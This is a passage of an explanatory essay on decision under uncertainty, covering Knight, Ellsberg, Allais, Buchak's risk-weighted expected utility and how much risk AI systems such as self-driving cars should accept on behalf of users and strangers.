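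The two kinds of caution are mathematically equivalent. Giving a weight of one quarter to the estimate has the same effect as using maxmin with a narrower set, in which the probability of black runs from 1/12 to 7/12. The formula works with either approach, but it does not determine how cautious to be.

Ellsberg pointed out that this cautious rule tends to favour leaving things as they are, because an established way of doing things usually has familiar risks, while a new one has unfamiliar ones. He added that confidence in the familiar option may be mistaken because it overlooks some hidden danger.

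### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians hold that a rational person's degrees of belief behave like probabilities, and that a probability is always available. Their argument starts from the idea that people's choices reveal their beliefs. If a woman would rather stake a prize on England winning a match than on Australia, she must think England more likely to win. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey connected a probability of 1/3 with a willingness to bet at odds of two to one.

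Savage then set out conditions on choices between bets. The chooser must be able to rank any two bets, and her rankings must be consistent. Her preference between two bets must not depend on a payoff that they share. If she prefers betting on one event to betting on another, she must still prefer it when the prize changes. Savage proved that anyone who meets these and a few more technical conditions chooses *as if* she had one definite probability for every event and maximised expected utility. Bayesians add that a rational person must meet the conditions. If they are right, a rational manufacturer already has a probability that her extension will pay, even if she has never written it down, and Knight's uncertainty is only poor information.

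The theory can represent poor information without a set of probabilities, through how much a single probability changes with new evidence. Suppose you have one coin that you know is fair, and another drawn at random from a bag in which half the coins land heads three quarters of the time and the other half one quarter of the time. You should give each coin a probability of 1/2 of landing heads. After seeing one head from each, you should still give 1/2 for the fair coin but 5/8 for the other, because you knew less about it.

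People can also include doubts about their own methods in their probabilities. Suppose a forecaster's model gives a project a 90 per cent chance of success, but she has only 70 per cent confidence in the model and would otherwise guess 50 per cent. Her forecast should be 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78 per cent. In a discussion on the LessWrong forum, *communicating effectively under knightian norms*, one commenter prefers to call this sort of doubt "model error", to distinguish it from the idea of a special uncertainty that nobody can quantify. A reply adds that the label "Knightian" wrongly suggests that the doubt is partly irreducible.

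Bayesians say the usual choices in the urn problem are a mistake. If the ball is yellow, the bets on red and on black both pay nothing, and the bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" both pay $100, so the possibility of yellow is no reason to favour either bet in a pair. If the ball is red or black, adding yellow to a bet doesn't change what it pays. Anyone who prefers red to black should therefore also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

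Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, strengthened the objection by comparing two packages in which a coin toss decides which bet you get. In package A, heads gives you the bet on red and tails the bet on black or yellow. In package B, heads gives you the bet on black and tails the bet on red or yellow. Someone with the usual preferences prefers A's bet however the coin lands. Yet both packages give an even chance of $100 whatever the colour of the ball. If it is black, for example, A wins on tails and B wins on heads.

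Ellsberg answered that the coin changes the problem. His answer has some merit, because the uncertainty about black and yellow cancels out within each package but not within a single bet. However, anyone who gives this answer can no longer judge a package by asking which bet she would want after each toss.

Some avoidance of unknown odds is good Bayesian practice. *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps*, another forum post, points out that the person offering the bet may want you to lose. If you suspect that he puts in few black balls when he offers a bet on black, and few yellow balls when he offers one on red or yellow, the usual choices are consistent. The post adds that other choices are less often rigged, so this defence does not justify a general habit of caution.

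The chooser lacks the facts needed to tell whether the habit leads to fewer wins. Ellsberg found that many people still prefer red to yellow after he removes one red ball. If they made that choice with 1,000 such urns, and yellow averaged 30 balls, they would win about 326 times instead of 337. But they don't know that yellow averages 30. Ellsberg saw no obvious reason to expect cautious choosers to do worse in the long run. His Bayesian critic objects that the estimate already includes the bad possibilities, so they should not count twice. His cautious chooser replies that the estimate is based on very little information.

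That reply leaves the theory of rational choice unsettled. Nehring complains in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* that the models built to accommodate Ellsberg's choices defend the rationality of those choices at best negatively, by rejecting one of Savage's conditions. The Bayesian theory is tidier, but Savage's theorem guarantees only that a person's probabilities are consistent with one another, not that they are sound. One manager may put the chance of growing demand at 0.2 and another at 0.8, and both can satisfy every condition. The factory extension then has an expected value of −£1.2 million for the first manager and £7.2 million for the second. Calculation cannot settle the decision between them until someone argues for one of the probabilities, which, with so little evidence, means weighing reasons.

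### Whether AI can compute the future

AI systems can search more records than any manager could read, which raises the question of how much uncertainty they could turn into measurable risk. In *Are the Futures Computable?*, an article in the Academy of Management Review, Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025) examine how new businesses use AI to gather and analyse information. Three of them, summarising their position elsewhere, say that Knightian uncertainty plays a central role in setting the limits of that use. In a commentary on the article, *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty*, Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) argue instead that the concept itself needs rethinking.

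There is a good case for rethinking Knight's distinction between estimates and statistical probabilities where the difficulty is incomplete knowledge. Knight found it hard to imagine a manufacturer relying on the success rate of past factory extensions, because the cases differ so much. A system that had read the accounts and planning documents of 5,000 extensions might find the 200 that resemble hers in the ways that matter. Her decision would then have seemed unique only because she could not read and compare enough cases herself. If there were also enough results to test the system's forecasts, the decision would rest somewhat less on estimate and more on statistics.

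Gathering more information does not help when the facts do not exist yet. Suppose a market has room for one more factory and five firms use the same forecasting system. If it forecasts enough demand for a firm to build and all five do, the forecast turns out wrong because they acted on it. A better system would have to account for how the other firms will respond, but their responses would depend on systems making the same kind of prediction. Entrepreneurs also create products that nobody has asked for, and past sales give no direct evidence of how customers will react to them.

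People face these obstacles too. A manager cannot know facts that do not exist, and she and four competitors may together build more factories than the market needs. An argument that the future is not computable is therefore not, by itself, a reason to prefer her judgement to a machine's. We would also need evidence that people guess better in such cases, and Knight himself thought that ordinary people had little sense of how reliable their own opinions were.

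The more immediate danger is that people may not see how little evidence a number is based on. Knight complained that an estimate takes the same form as a real probability. A forecasting system can likewise report a 62 per cent chance of success both for a loan that resembles 10,000 earlier loans and for a product that resembles no earlier product. A manager who sees only "62 per cent" cannot tell which kind of forecast she has. She needs to know how many comparable cases the system used and how accurate its earlier forecasts were.

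### Original and derived judgement

Nicolai Foss and Peter Klein, two economists who built a theory of the firm on Knight's ideas, distinguish the original judgement of owners from the derived judgement of the people they employ. An owner exercises original judgement when she decides how to use resources she owns. She may then let a manager choose suppliers, set prices and open new branches. The manager's judgement may be excellent and cover nearly everything the firm does, but it is derived because he exercises it with her permission, which she can withdraw.

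An AI system that runs a business has no assets of its own at stake, so any judgement it exercises is derived. This does not show that it cannot judge, since the same is true of a hired manager, and nobody concludes that he cannot. Whether judgement is derived depends on who holds the authority and the assets, regardless of how well the system does the job. How well it judges has to be assessed from its record.

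Knight would have gone further and denied that the manager makes the responsible decision at all. He argued that "control" in a large firm consists mainly of choosing someone else to do the controlling. A company head with a free hand and a fixed salary is like a machine operator in this respect, because both have the routine task of using their best judgement, and the real uncertainty lies in the decision to appoint them. He added that only someone with wealth or future earnings to lose can bear that uncertainty for others.

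On this view, an owner who puts an AI system in charge still makes the most important decision, which is choosing the system. The argument is weaker when she cannot assess the system. A shareholder who approves one because every competitor uses it has made the responsible decision in Knight's sense, but she has hardly exercised judgement. Ownership is neither necessary nor sufficient for good judgement.

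An AI system may in one respect be easier for an owner to assess than a person. Knight thought employers had to judge managers largely by intuition because they could seldom observe enough of a manager's decisions on similar problems. A firm can test a copy of an AI system on thousands of past or invented cases before giving it any authority. This gives the firm a real success rate, but the rate is a sound guide only if the test cases resemble future ones, which is the difficulty Knight started from.

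Using copies of one system also weakens the protection that owners get from having many managers. Forty shop managers make different mistakes, so one who orders too much stock may offset another who orders too little. If one system runs all forty shops and misreads a change in fashion, it may order too much for all of them.

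## How much risk to accept

People who agree about the probabilities may still disagree about whether a risk is worth taking. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of Nate and Kate, who are each planning a dinner. Both would enjoy a fashionable new restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre old one, but they are certain of a table at the old one and have about a 50 per cent chance of getting into the new one. Nate tries the new restaurant and Kate chooses the old one. If the mediocre dinner is worth 1, the better one 2.2 and no dinner 0, the gamble has an expected value of 1.1, so Kate gives up a little expected enjoyment for certainty.

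Decision theorists disagree about whether she has made a mistake. If she has, the probabilities and her values already settled what she should do. Otherwise, she also had to decide how much risk to accept.

### Two reasons for caution

Much caution about money, like the pauper's refusal of Bernoulli's lottery ticket, is explained by diminishing marginal utility, which means that each further unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. Someone may prefer a certain £100 to a 50 per cent chance of £300, although the gamble is worth £150 on average. If the first £100 would make more difference to her than the next £200, she maximises expected utility by taking the certain £100.

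Pure risk aversion is caution that remains even when a person values each further unit of a good as much as the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between none and two. The first cannot tolerate more than one cup, so the toss is worth only half a cup to her. The second would enjoy two cups twice as much as one, so the toss is worth a full cup to her on average. Only her attitude to risk, a strong reluctance to give up a guaranteed cup, explains her choice.

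The diminishing value of money cannot plausibly explain all of people's caution. Suppose someone turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, and would do so however rich she was. If diminishing value were her only reason, the next $110 would have to be worth less to her than the last $100. The value of a dollar would then fall by at least an eleventh with every $210 she acquired. Once she was $21,000 richer, another dollar would be worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it is worth to her now. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that such a person must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so people who refuse the small bet probably have another reason, which may be pure risk aversion or a particular dislike of losses.

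### One life for certain, or a chance of three

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma describes a case in which diminishing value cannot explain risk aversion. A rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. At Accident 1, the team will certainly save one person. At Accident 2, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. The expected number of lives saved is 1 at Accident 1 and 1.5 at Accident 2. The third person's life matters as much as the first person's, so a coordinator who chooses Accident 1 is averse to risk itself.

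Thoma thinks that many people would choose Accident 1 after careful thought, and that they would be neither irrational nor immoral. For anyone who doubts this, she lowers the chance of saving three to 34 per cent. Accident 2 still has the higher expected number, at 1.02, but it is hard to see what would be wrong with saving one person for certain. (Her coordinator faces a single choice. Over thousands of similar calls, the gamble would almost certainly save more people.)

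Some people may instead choose Accident 1 because they feel they owe more to a person they can certainly save than to three people who will probably die anyway. Thoma asks us to suppose that all other moral considerations are equal, but such considerations may still influence our intuitions. A medical version with only one patient avoids this problem. The patient can have ten more years of life for certain, or a 34 per cent chance of thirty years and otherwise immediate death. She expects every year to be as good as the last. The gamble offers 10.2 years on average, but it is hard to believe that everyone who refused it would be confused.

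### Risk-weighted expected utility

Lara Buchak, a philosopher, set out a theory of choice for such people in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. To utilities and probabilities, Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, adds a third component, a function r that expresses how much weight a person gives to a benefit she has only some chance of receiving. She values an option in three steps:

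1. Start with the utility of the worst outcome.
2. Take the next outcome up, and multiply the improvement by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well.
3. Continue up to the best outcome, and add everything together.

For outcomes with utilities u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub> and u<sub>3</sub>, from worst to best, the value is

u<sub>1</sub> + r(p<sub>2</sub>)(u<sub>2</sub> − u<sub>1</sub>) + r(p<sub>3</sub>)(u<sub>3</sub> − u<sub>2</sub>),

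where p<sub>2</sub> is the chance of getting at least u<sub>2</sub>, and p<sub>3</sub> the chance of getting u<sub>3</sub>. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a one in two chance of a benefit counts for only a quarter of it.

A coordinator with r(p) = p² gives Accident 1 a value of 1. She values Accident 2 at 0.5² × 3 = 0.75 if the chance of saving three is 50 per cent, and at 0.34² × 3 = 0.35 if it is 34 per cent. She should choose Accident 1 in both cases, and would switch only if the chance of saving three rose above about 58 per cent. A less risk-averse coordinator with r(p) = p<sup>1.2</sup> would value Accident 2 at 1.31 with a 50 per cent chance and at 0.82 with a 34 per cent chance, so she would choose it only in the first case.

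Buchak's own example has more outcomes. A man can take a dull, stable job with a utility of 4, or join a risky start-up:

| How the start-up does | Utility | Improvement | Chance of at least this | Contribution if r(p) = p | Contribution if r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate success | 4 | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.92 |
| Great success | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
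| Amazing success | 7 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Total | | | | 4.01 | 3.10 |

The start-up has slightly higher expected utility than the stable job, but it ranks clearly below it if r(p) = p². For someone who enjoys risk and has r(p) = √p, the start-up scores 4.88.

The function r represents how much weight a person gives to worse outcomes, not how likely he thinks they are. The cautious man agrees that the start-up has an 80 per cent chance of at least moderate success, but he gives more weight to what his life would be like if it failed.

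John Quiggin had published the same formula in 1982 to describe how people behave, as Easwaran (2026) points out in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*. Buchak claims that people who follow it can be rational. In her view, someone who takes suitable means to her ends must give some weight to every improvement in a possible outcome, but that weight need not be proportional to the improvement's probability. The function r must therefore rise whenever p does.

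This requirement excludes maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best and ignoring everything else. A coordinator who followed maximin would be indifferent between a 1 per cent and a 99 per cent chance of saving three people, because in both cases she might save nobody. Easwaran extends Buchak's theory to give the worst outcome infinite weight, so that it takes priority but improvements to other outcomes still count.

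### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that reveal a similar attitude. Someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Second choice, safer | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
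| Second choice, riskier | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second, but no assignment of utilities makes both decisions maximise expected utility. Let nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1, and $5 million a utility of v. Taking the certain million maximises expected utility only if 1 is more than 0.89 + 0.1v, which means that 0.1v is less than 0.11. Taking the chance of $5 million in the second choice maximises it only if 0.1v is more than 0.11.

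Buchak's theory allows both. Let v be 2 and r(p) be p². The certain million scores 1, while the risky option scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 ≈ 0.99. In the second choice, the safer option scores 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and the riskier one 0.1² × 2 = 0.02. The certain million scores higher because it guarantees a good result. Neither option in the second choice guarantees a prize, so the chooser may as well try for the larger one.

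The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that most people choose in this way, but *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) discusses experiments with less clear results. In a 1968 study, about 40 per cent of participants made both of the usual choices. After reading arguments for each side, 80 per cent in one experiment and 50 per cent in another found the argument for Allais's pattern more logical. In a 2003 study that used health outcomes instead of money, 14 of 38 participants followed Allais's pattern.

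Their motives are also uncertain. The philosopher James Joyce suggests that people treat the certain million as already theirs, and so overrate the pain of losing it. Only seven of the 14 people in the health study explained both choices. Two gave reasons that fit Buchak's theory, two gave reasons closer to Joyce's explanation, and three mixed the two. The sample is tiny, but at least some people seem to reason as Buchak describes.

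### The sure-thing principle

Critics of Buchak's theory think Allais's pattern is a mistake. In each choice, both options pay the same on tickets 1 to 89. On the remaining eleven tickets, the two choices are identical. Savage's condition about shared payoffs, the sure-thing principle, therefore requires anyone who plays safe in the first choice to play safe in the second. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition has the same effect, because the shared tickets amount to a third lottery mixed into both options.

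John Broome defends the principle by arguing that if we value an option only for what it might bring about, our reasons must come from what would happen on each ticket, since only one ticket will be drawn. Buchak denies that this follows. Thoma's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* explains that certainty is a feature of a whole set of possible outcomes, so inspecting the tickets one at a time cannot reveal it. A person who wants to be sure of a million has a reason that involves all 100 tickets. Broome's argument will not persuade her unless she already accepts that reasons must come from single outcomes.

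Some theorists keep the principle and describe the outcomes more fully. Someone who draws ticket 100 after refusing a certain million gets "nothing, and regret", which is worse than plain nothing. Similarly, Clatterbuck and colleagues mention the objection that Kate does not really share Nate's values, because she also values reliability.

This approach works well when the extra feature is a real part of the experience. For example, someone who had a 99 per cent chance of a trip to Venice and missed out may prefer a boring evening to a film about Venice, because the film would make the disappointment worse. But if theorists can add a feature whenever they need one, the theory no longer rules anything out. Even a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could claim to be consistent, on the grounds that "A when the alternative is B" differs from "A when the alternative is C".

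Richard Pettigrew found a systematic way to build a person's caution into the values of the outcomes. Suppose an option yields utilities of 3, 5 and 6 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Someone with r(p) = p² values it at 4.14. Pettigrew's method gives the outcomes new values of 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, which have an ordinary expected value of 4.14. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, accepts that the method is consistent but objects that the best outcome now has the lowest value. The order of the new values can also change if we move the zero point of the original scale. So although the new values can reproduce a person's choices, they do not measure how much she wants each outcome.

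### Sure losses and unwelcome information

Other objections concern several choices in a row. Joyce imagines Jacob, who values every cent equally and has r(p) = p². One bookmaker offers him, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 with a probability of 0.3. A second bookmaker will buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. Taken separately, both offers look bad to Jacob. The bet is worth only 9 cents to him (0.3² of a dollar), and he would want at least 51 cents to take on the risk of paying out. But if he refuses both, he misses a certain profit of 40 cents. A risk-neutral bettor values the bet at 30 cents and accepts both offers.

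Buchak replies that Jacob should not consider the offers separately. If he knows the second is coming, he can see that accepting both is worth 40 cents, and he should buy the first bet as part of that plan. If he does not know, he misses the profit, but he has not turned down money he knew he could have. This answers the charge of irrationality, but the risk-neutral bettor still has a practical advantage, because he makes the profit without having to foresee the second offer.

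Free information is a harder problem for the theory. Consider someone with r(p) = p² who prefers the certain $1 million in Allais's first choice. Before she chooses, a friend offers to tell her whether the winning ticket is among the last eleven. If it is, the risky option gives her a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, which scores (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65 against 1 for the safe option, so she will take the risk. If it is not, both options pay $1 million. Listening to her friend therefore amounts to choosing the risky option, which she currently values at 0.99. She would refuse to listen even if offered a small prize for listening. An expected utility maximiser never has this reason to avoid free information.

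Rachael Briggs argues that the refusal is irrational, because a better plan was available. The woman could have listened, collected the prize and taken the certain million anyway. Buchak's reply depends on how people plan:

- A naive chooser listens, intending to take the certain million, and then changes her mind.
- A sophisticated chooser predicts that she would change her mind, and refuses to listen.
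- A resolute chooser listens, collects the prize and keeps to her plan.

Buchak agrees that naive choice is irrational and points out that resolute choosers lose nothing. As for sophisticated choosers, she argues that a person who can control what her later self will do should be resolute instead, and that if she cannot, Briggs's plan was never available to her. Two people who cannot rely on each other may likewise end up with a result they both dislike, without either being irrational.

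The reply is consistent, but a resolute chooser who learns that the ticket is among the last eleven must still take the certain million, even though she would then prefer to gamble.

### Money as a gamble

Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raised a different problem in 2017. Buchak's rule applies to final outcomes, but people want money for what it leads to, which is uncertain. A million dollars might buy a house where the children thrive, or one with lead in the soil. A person who follows the rule must consider everything a prize might lead to before she can evaluate a gamble for it, while an expected utility maximiser can give the prize a single value and use it in every gamble.

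Thoma and Weisberg represented each of Allais's prizes as a bell-shaped spread of possible utilities, centred on 0, 1 and 2. With a spread of 0.2 or more, no function of the form r(p) = p<sup>x</sup> produces the usual choices. With a spread of 0.1, some functions do, but a spread that small implies that the chooser is almost perfectly certain a million dollars would improve her life.

Buchak answered that the spreads should be lopsided because a large sum mainly protects people from the worst possibilities. If the spreads are lopsided and the values of $1 million and $5 million are closer together, the usual choices follow in more cases. She added that people in a thought experiment take the prizes at face value. Thoma and Weisberg (2019) describe technical and philosophical problems with both answers in *No escape from Allais*. Their criticism weakens Buchak's account of Allais more than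 her account of the rescue case, since people value lives for their own sake.

### What utility measures

The disagreement about the rescue centre depends largely on what utility is. Suppose a coordinator believes that saving three people is exactly three times as good as saving one, but is indifferent between saving one for certain and having a 58 per cent chance of saving three. Her preferences between lotteries meet all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, including independence, so she would not make the usual Allais choices. Their theorem guarantees that some utilities represent her preferences. If saving nobody has a utility of 0 and saving three a utility of 1, saving one has a utility of 0.58. Accident 2 therefore has an expected utility of 0.5 in one of Thoma's cases and 0.34 in the other, and she maximises expected utility by choosing Accident 1 in both.

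On what Thoma calls the formal reading, utility is just whatever number represents a person's consistent preferences, and it need not measure how good an outcome is. The figure of 0.58 combines the coordinator's view of how good it is to save one life with her attitude to risk. Another coordinator could agree with her about the value of every life but have a figure of 0.33 because her attitude to risk differs. Each of them has to supply her own attitude to risk before the calculation can give her an answer.

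Thoma says this reading is popular among economists, and Savage presented his theory this way. It avoids measuring value directly, but it makes the theory little use as a guide to choosing. People whose preferences already meet the conditions can just follow those preferences, while anyone else has no utility function to maximise and can learn only that something must change. The reading also gives the two coffee drinkers the same utilities, although they have different reasons for their choice.

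On the substantive reading, utility measures real value, or how far an outcome satisfies a person's goals. If three lives are three times as good as one, they have three times the utility. Accident 2 is then the better choice at 34 per cent as well as at 50, and the calculation settles the matter. Bentham and Mill took utility to be pleasure and the absence of pain, while Richard Jeffrey took it to be strength of desire. Thoma finds this reading throughout moral philosophy and in the design of AI systems, where engineers build a system to maximise the expected achievement of a goal they specify.

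This reading fits the idea that utility is something worth having more of, but it rules out any pure risk aversion, however large the stakes. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare a coin toss to win 10 or lose 1 with a coin toss to win 1,000,010 or lose 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5. If these numbers measure real value, a rational person must be indifferent between the two.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem cannot show that the coordinator with a figure of 0.58 should maximise expected *value*. She meets all of the theorem's conditions, so someone who thinks she is irrational needs a further argument.

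Pettigrew offers an argument based on accuracy. Suppose one bet on a fair coin pays 100 on heads and 0 on tails, and another pays the reverse. A risk-neutral person values each bet at 50, and a cautious person with r(p) = p² values each at 25. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other 0. The risk-neutral person's squared errors add up to 50² + 50² = 5,000, and the cautious person's to 75² + 25² = 6,250. The cautious person's valuations are therefore less accurate whatever happens.

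Buchak concedes that on her theory valuations cannot be attempts at accuracy in this sense. But she denies that they need to be, because people value options in order to rank them, not to forecast what they will pay. That seems right, since the cautious person knows the odds as well as anyone and would say 50 if asked for the average payout.

Other theorists do not fit neatly into either camp. The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood accepts that utility measures preferences, and concludes that rational people should maximise a kind of expected goodness instead. Buchak's theory works whether utilities are real states of mind or constructed from preferences. It keeps utility and attitude to risk apart, so it can distinguish the two coffee drinkers. Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that Buchak accepts that people who maximise expected utility are rational. She denies only that everyone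 has to do so, which means a coordinator who sends the team to Accident 2 makes no mistake either.

For a single choice like the coordinator's, Buchak's more permissive view is easier to defend. The arguments about sequences of choices show that pure risk aversion can be inconvenient, not that saving one person for certain is an error. Permissiveness has limits, however. Buchak's formal conditions allow a coordinator with r(p) = p<sup>110</sup>, who would save one person rather than take a 99 per cent chance of saving three, but the three people at Accident 2 could reasonably complain that she was far too afraid of failing.

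## Accepting risk on behalf of other people

A patient who gives up a guaranteed ten years of life for a 34 per cent chance of thirty years is risking her own life. If she is unconscious and her surgeon makes the same choice for her, the odds and the years at stake are the same, but she faces a danger she never agreed to. When a decision puts several people in danger, someone must also decide how to share the risk among them and whose level of caution to follow.

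### Consent and fair shares

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical Risk for AI*, distinguish people who decide on a risk, people who benefit from it and people who face it. A mountaineer does all three. With a self-driving taxi, the company collects the fare and decides how cautiously the car drives. The passenger gets a ride and accepts some danger by climbing in. A pedestrian faces danger without deciding anything or gaining much. Douglas and colleagues borrow the idea of domination from republican political theory to describe what can go wrong for people like the pedestrian, who depend on a decision they have no say in.

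Decision-makers can rarely ask permission from everyone they put at risk. If each pedestrian could veto the risk from each car, nobody could drive. Drivers impose similar risks on one another and all gain from being able to drive, but that is a poor justification for the risk to a child who lives beside a busy road and never travels by car.

How the risk is shared matters as well as its total size. Suppose a factory can release its fumes so that 1,000 neighbours each face a one in a million chance of death every year, or so that a single neighbour faces a one in a thousand chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 a year either way, so a calculation that counts only deaths rates the two plans equally. Yet the single neighbour has good reason to complain. Thoma makes the same point with two people, one of whom must suffer a harm. Tossing a coin seems fairer than picking one of them, although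 the harm is equally bad in both cases. A theorist can count unfairness as a bad outcome, but then has to say how many deaths would be equally bad.

### The moral proxy problem

Thoma sets fairness aside to concentrate on whose caution a machine should have. She considers machines that make decisions but cannot bear moral responsibility for them, and treats each one as a moral proxy, meaning that it decides on behalf of some person or group. Her argument goes like this:

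1. A machine could act for a low-level agent, such as its user or the driver it replaces. It could also act for a high-level agent, such as the designer or regulator who controls the whole fleet.
2. A low-level agent faces a single choice. Reasonable people are often averse to risk in such choices, so a machine that acts for them must sometimes be averse to risk too.
3. A high-level agent settles thousands of similar choices at once. Taking the option with the higher expected value every time will almost certainly produce a better total.
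4. A machine that acts for a high-level agent should therefore be risk-neutral.
5. One machine cannot follow both recommendations, so its designers have to decide whom it acts for.

In Thoma's driving example, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the side of the road. A car carrying two people is coming up behind in the next lane. The self-driving car's passenger is safe whatever happens.

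| | Who might die | Chance | Expected deaths | Expected deaths in 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | the pedestrian | 0.3% | 0.003 | 300 |
| Change lanes | two people in the other car | 0.1% | 0.002 | 200 |

A risk-neutral car would change lanes. Thoma thinks that many people would stay in lane to avoid any chance of killing two people, and she defends their caution as she does in the rescue case. A regulator considering 100,000 such encounters would expect staying in lane to kill about 100 more people than changing lanes. Over that many encounters, changing lanes has less than a 1 per cent chance of killing more than 250 people, and staying in lane has an even smaller chance of killing fewer than 250.

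Caution favours staying in lane only if it takes an unusual form. Someone with r(p) = p², who would refuse the rescue gamble, would still change lanes. Her attitude roughly doubles the weight of both dangers, to 0.006 for staying and 0.004 for changing, so staying still counts as the greater danger. To prefer staying, she would have to give a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster more than half the weight of a 0.3 per cent chance. Some people may do that. Others may feel that steering into someone's path is worse than driving on, but that is a separate moral consideration, which Thoma asks us to leave out.

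Whatever their attitudes to risk, the pedestrian is safest if the car changes lanes, and the people in the other car are safest if it does not. Staying in lane therefore doesn't reflect the caution of anyone in danger either. A passenger who wants the car to stay is in no danger herself and is being cautious about how many other people die.

One argument for letting machines act for their users is weaker when the machines' choices put strangers at risk. A manufacturer could let each user choose a risk setting, or poll the public and build in the typical answer. People who favour personal settings say that a compulsory one would be paternalistic, and that the state and the manufacturer should stay neutral where reasonable people disagree. Thoma observes that a rule is paternalistic only if the choice belonged to the user to begin with. It is doubtful that the choice does belong to the user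 when the setting determines what happens to strangers.

Users and regulators sometimes want the same thing. If every owner chose a selfish setting, everyone might be worse off than under a shared, more considerate one, so each owner has a reason to accept a common rule. Thoma argues that the lane case is different, because one car's choice does not change the odds for another, and a cautious user would not endorse a risk-neutral car. But the user is also a potential victim. If she is equally likely to be the pedestrian or either person in the other car, her chance of dying is 0.1 per cent when the car stays in lane and 0.067 per cent when it changes. Even a very cautious person prefers the smaller chance of the same loss. The argument is weaker for people who nearly always travel by car, since they would bear more of the danger from changing lanes and benefit less.

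### Repeating the rescue gamble

Before such machines existed, hardly anyone made these choices for many cases at once. A rescue coordinator rarely faces the same dilemma twice, and a driver in an emergency has no time to consult a guideline. A designer can decide thousands of cases in advance. The difference this makes depends on the number of cases and the size of the gamble's advantage.

When the team can save one person for certain or take a 50 per cent chance of saving three, a hundred independent rescues are enough. The gamble then saves 150 people on average, and Thoma puts the chance of saving fewer than 100 at less than 0.5 per cent. At 34 per cent, the advantage is only 0.02 lives per rescue and takes much longer to show:

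| Independent rescues | Saved by the safe policy | Average saved by gambling | Chance that gambling saves fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.02 | 66% |
| 100 | 100 | 102 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,020 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,200 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 102,000 | about 4 in a million |

The average total gain from gambling grows in proportion to the number of rescues, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. Over 1,000 rescues, gambling gains 20 lives on average, with a standard deviation of about 45. Over 100,000 rescues, it gains 2,000 lives on average, with a standard deviation of about 450.

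A regulator planning 1,000 rescues could still choose the safe policy. If she applies r(p) = p² to the total number of people saved, she values the gambling policy at about 995 lives, compared with a certain 1,000. For 10,000 rescues, she values it at about 10,120 lives, compared with a certain 10,000, so she switches to gambling. Her attitude to risk hasn't changed, but over enough independent rescues the total becomes so predictable that her caution makes little difference. Thoma's argument gives a cautious regulator a reason to build risk-neutral machines, but it doesn't show that caution is a mistake.

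### Single catastrophes and shared failures

Some gambles happen only once. A government that approves an experiment with a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying a city cannot count on thousands of similar experiments to even out the result. A large enough disaster could also prevent any later gambles. For a decision like this, the government is in the same position as the coordinator with one rescue team, and the aggregation argument for risk-neutrality does not apply.

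Repetition does not help if all the cases succeed or fail together. Suppose a new rescue technique has a 34 per cent chance of working, in which case it saves three people every time, and otherwise it never saves anyone. Over 100,000 rescues, the expected number of people saved is still 102,000, but the chance of doing worse than the safe policy remains 66 per cent. Machines that run the same software are prone to failing together, as are the forty shops that rely on one ordering system.

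A small error in the estimate can do as much damage. The gamble breaks even at a chance of one in three. If the true figure is 32 per cent instead of 34, gambling 100,000 times would save about 96,000 people, while the safe policy would save 100,000. Over so many rescues, the gamble is almost certain to save fewer people. Changing lanes also loses its advantage if the true chance of a crash is 0.15 per cent instead of 0.1. A manufacturer could try the policy on part of the fleet first, but it would need tens of thousands of encounters to tell those two figures apart.

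Thoma does not choose between the two framings, and she says in a shorter essay on the problem that the right answer may vary with the context. More people may die overall if machines act for their users, but having machines act for a regulator gives companies or governments control over choices that individuals used to make. Users may then have to live with results they would never have chosen.

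Whether the danger falls on the user or on others seems a good guide. A car with one passenger might have two possible routes, one always slightly slow and the other usually quick but occasionally very slow. Nobody else loses if the car follows her attitude to risk. For frequent, independent dangers to strangers, the regulator's framing is more convincing, provided someone has checked the probabilities.

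### Choosing for someone whose attitude is unknown

A reader of Thoma's essay objected that the low-level framing may give no answer. If a person could reasonably go to either accident, a designer who copies that person still does not know what to build. Someone who cannot ask the people concerned needs a default.

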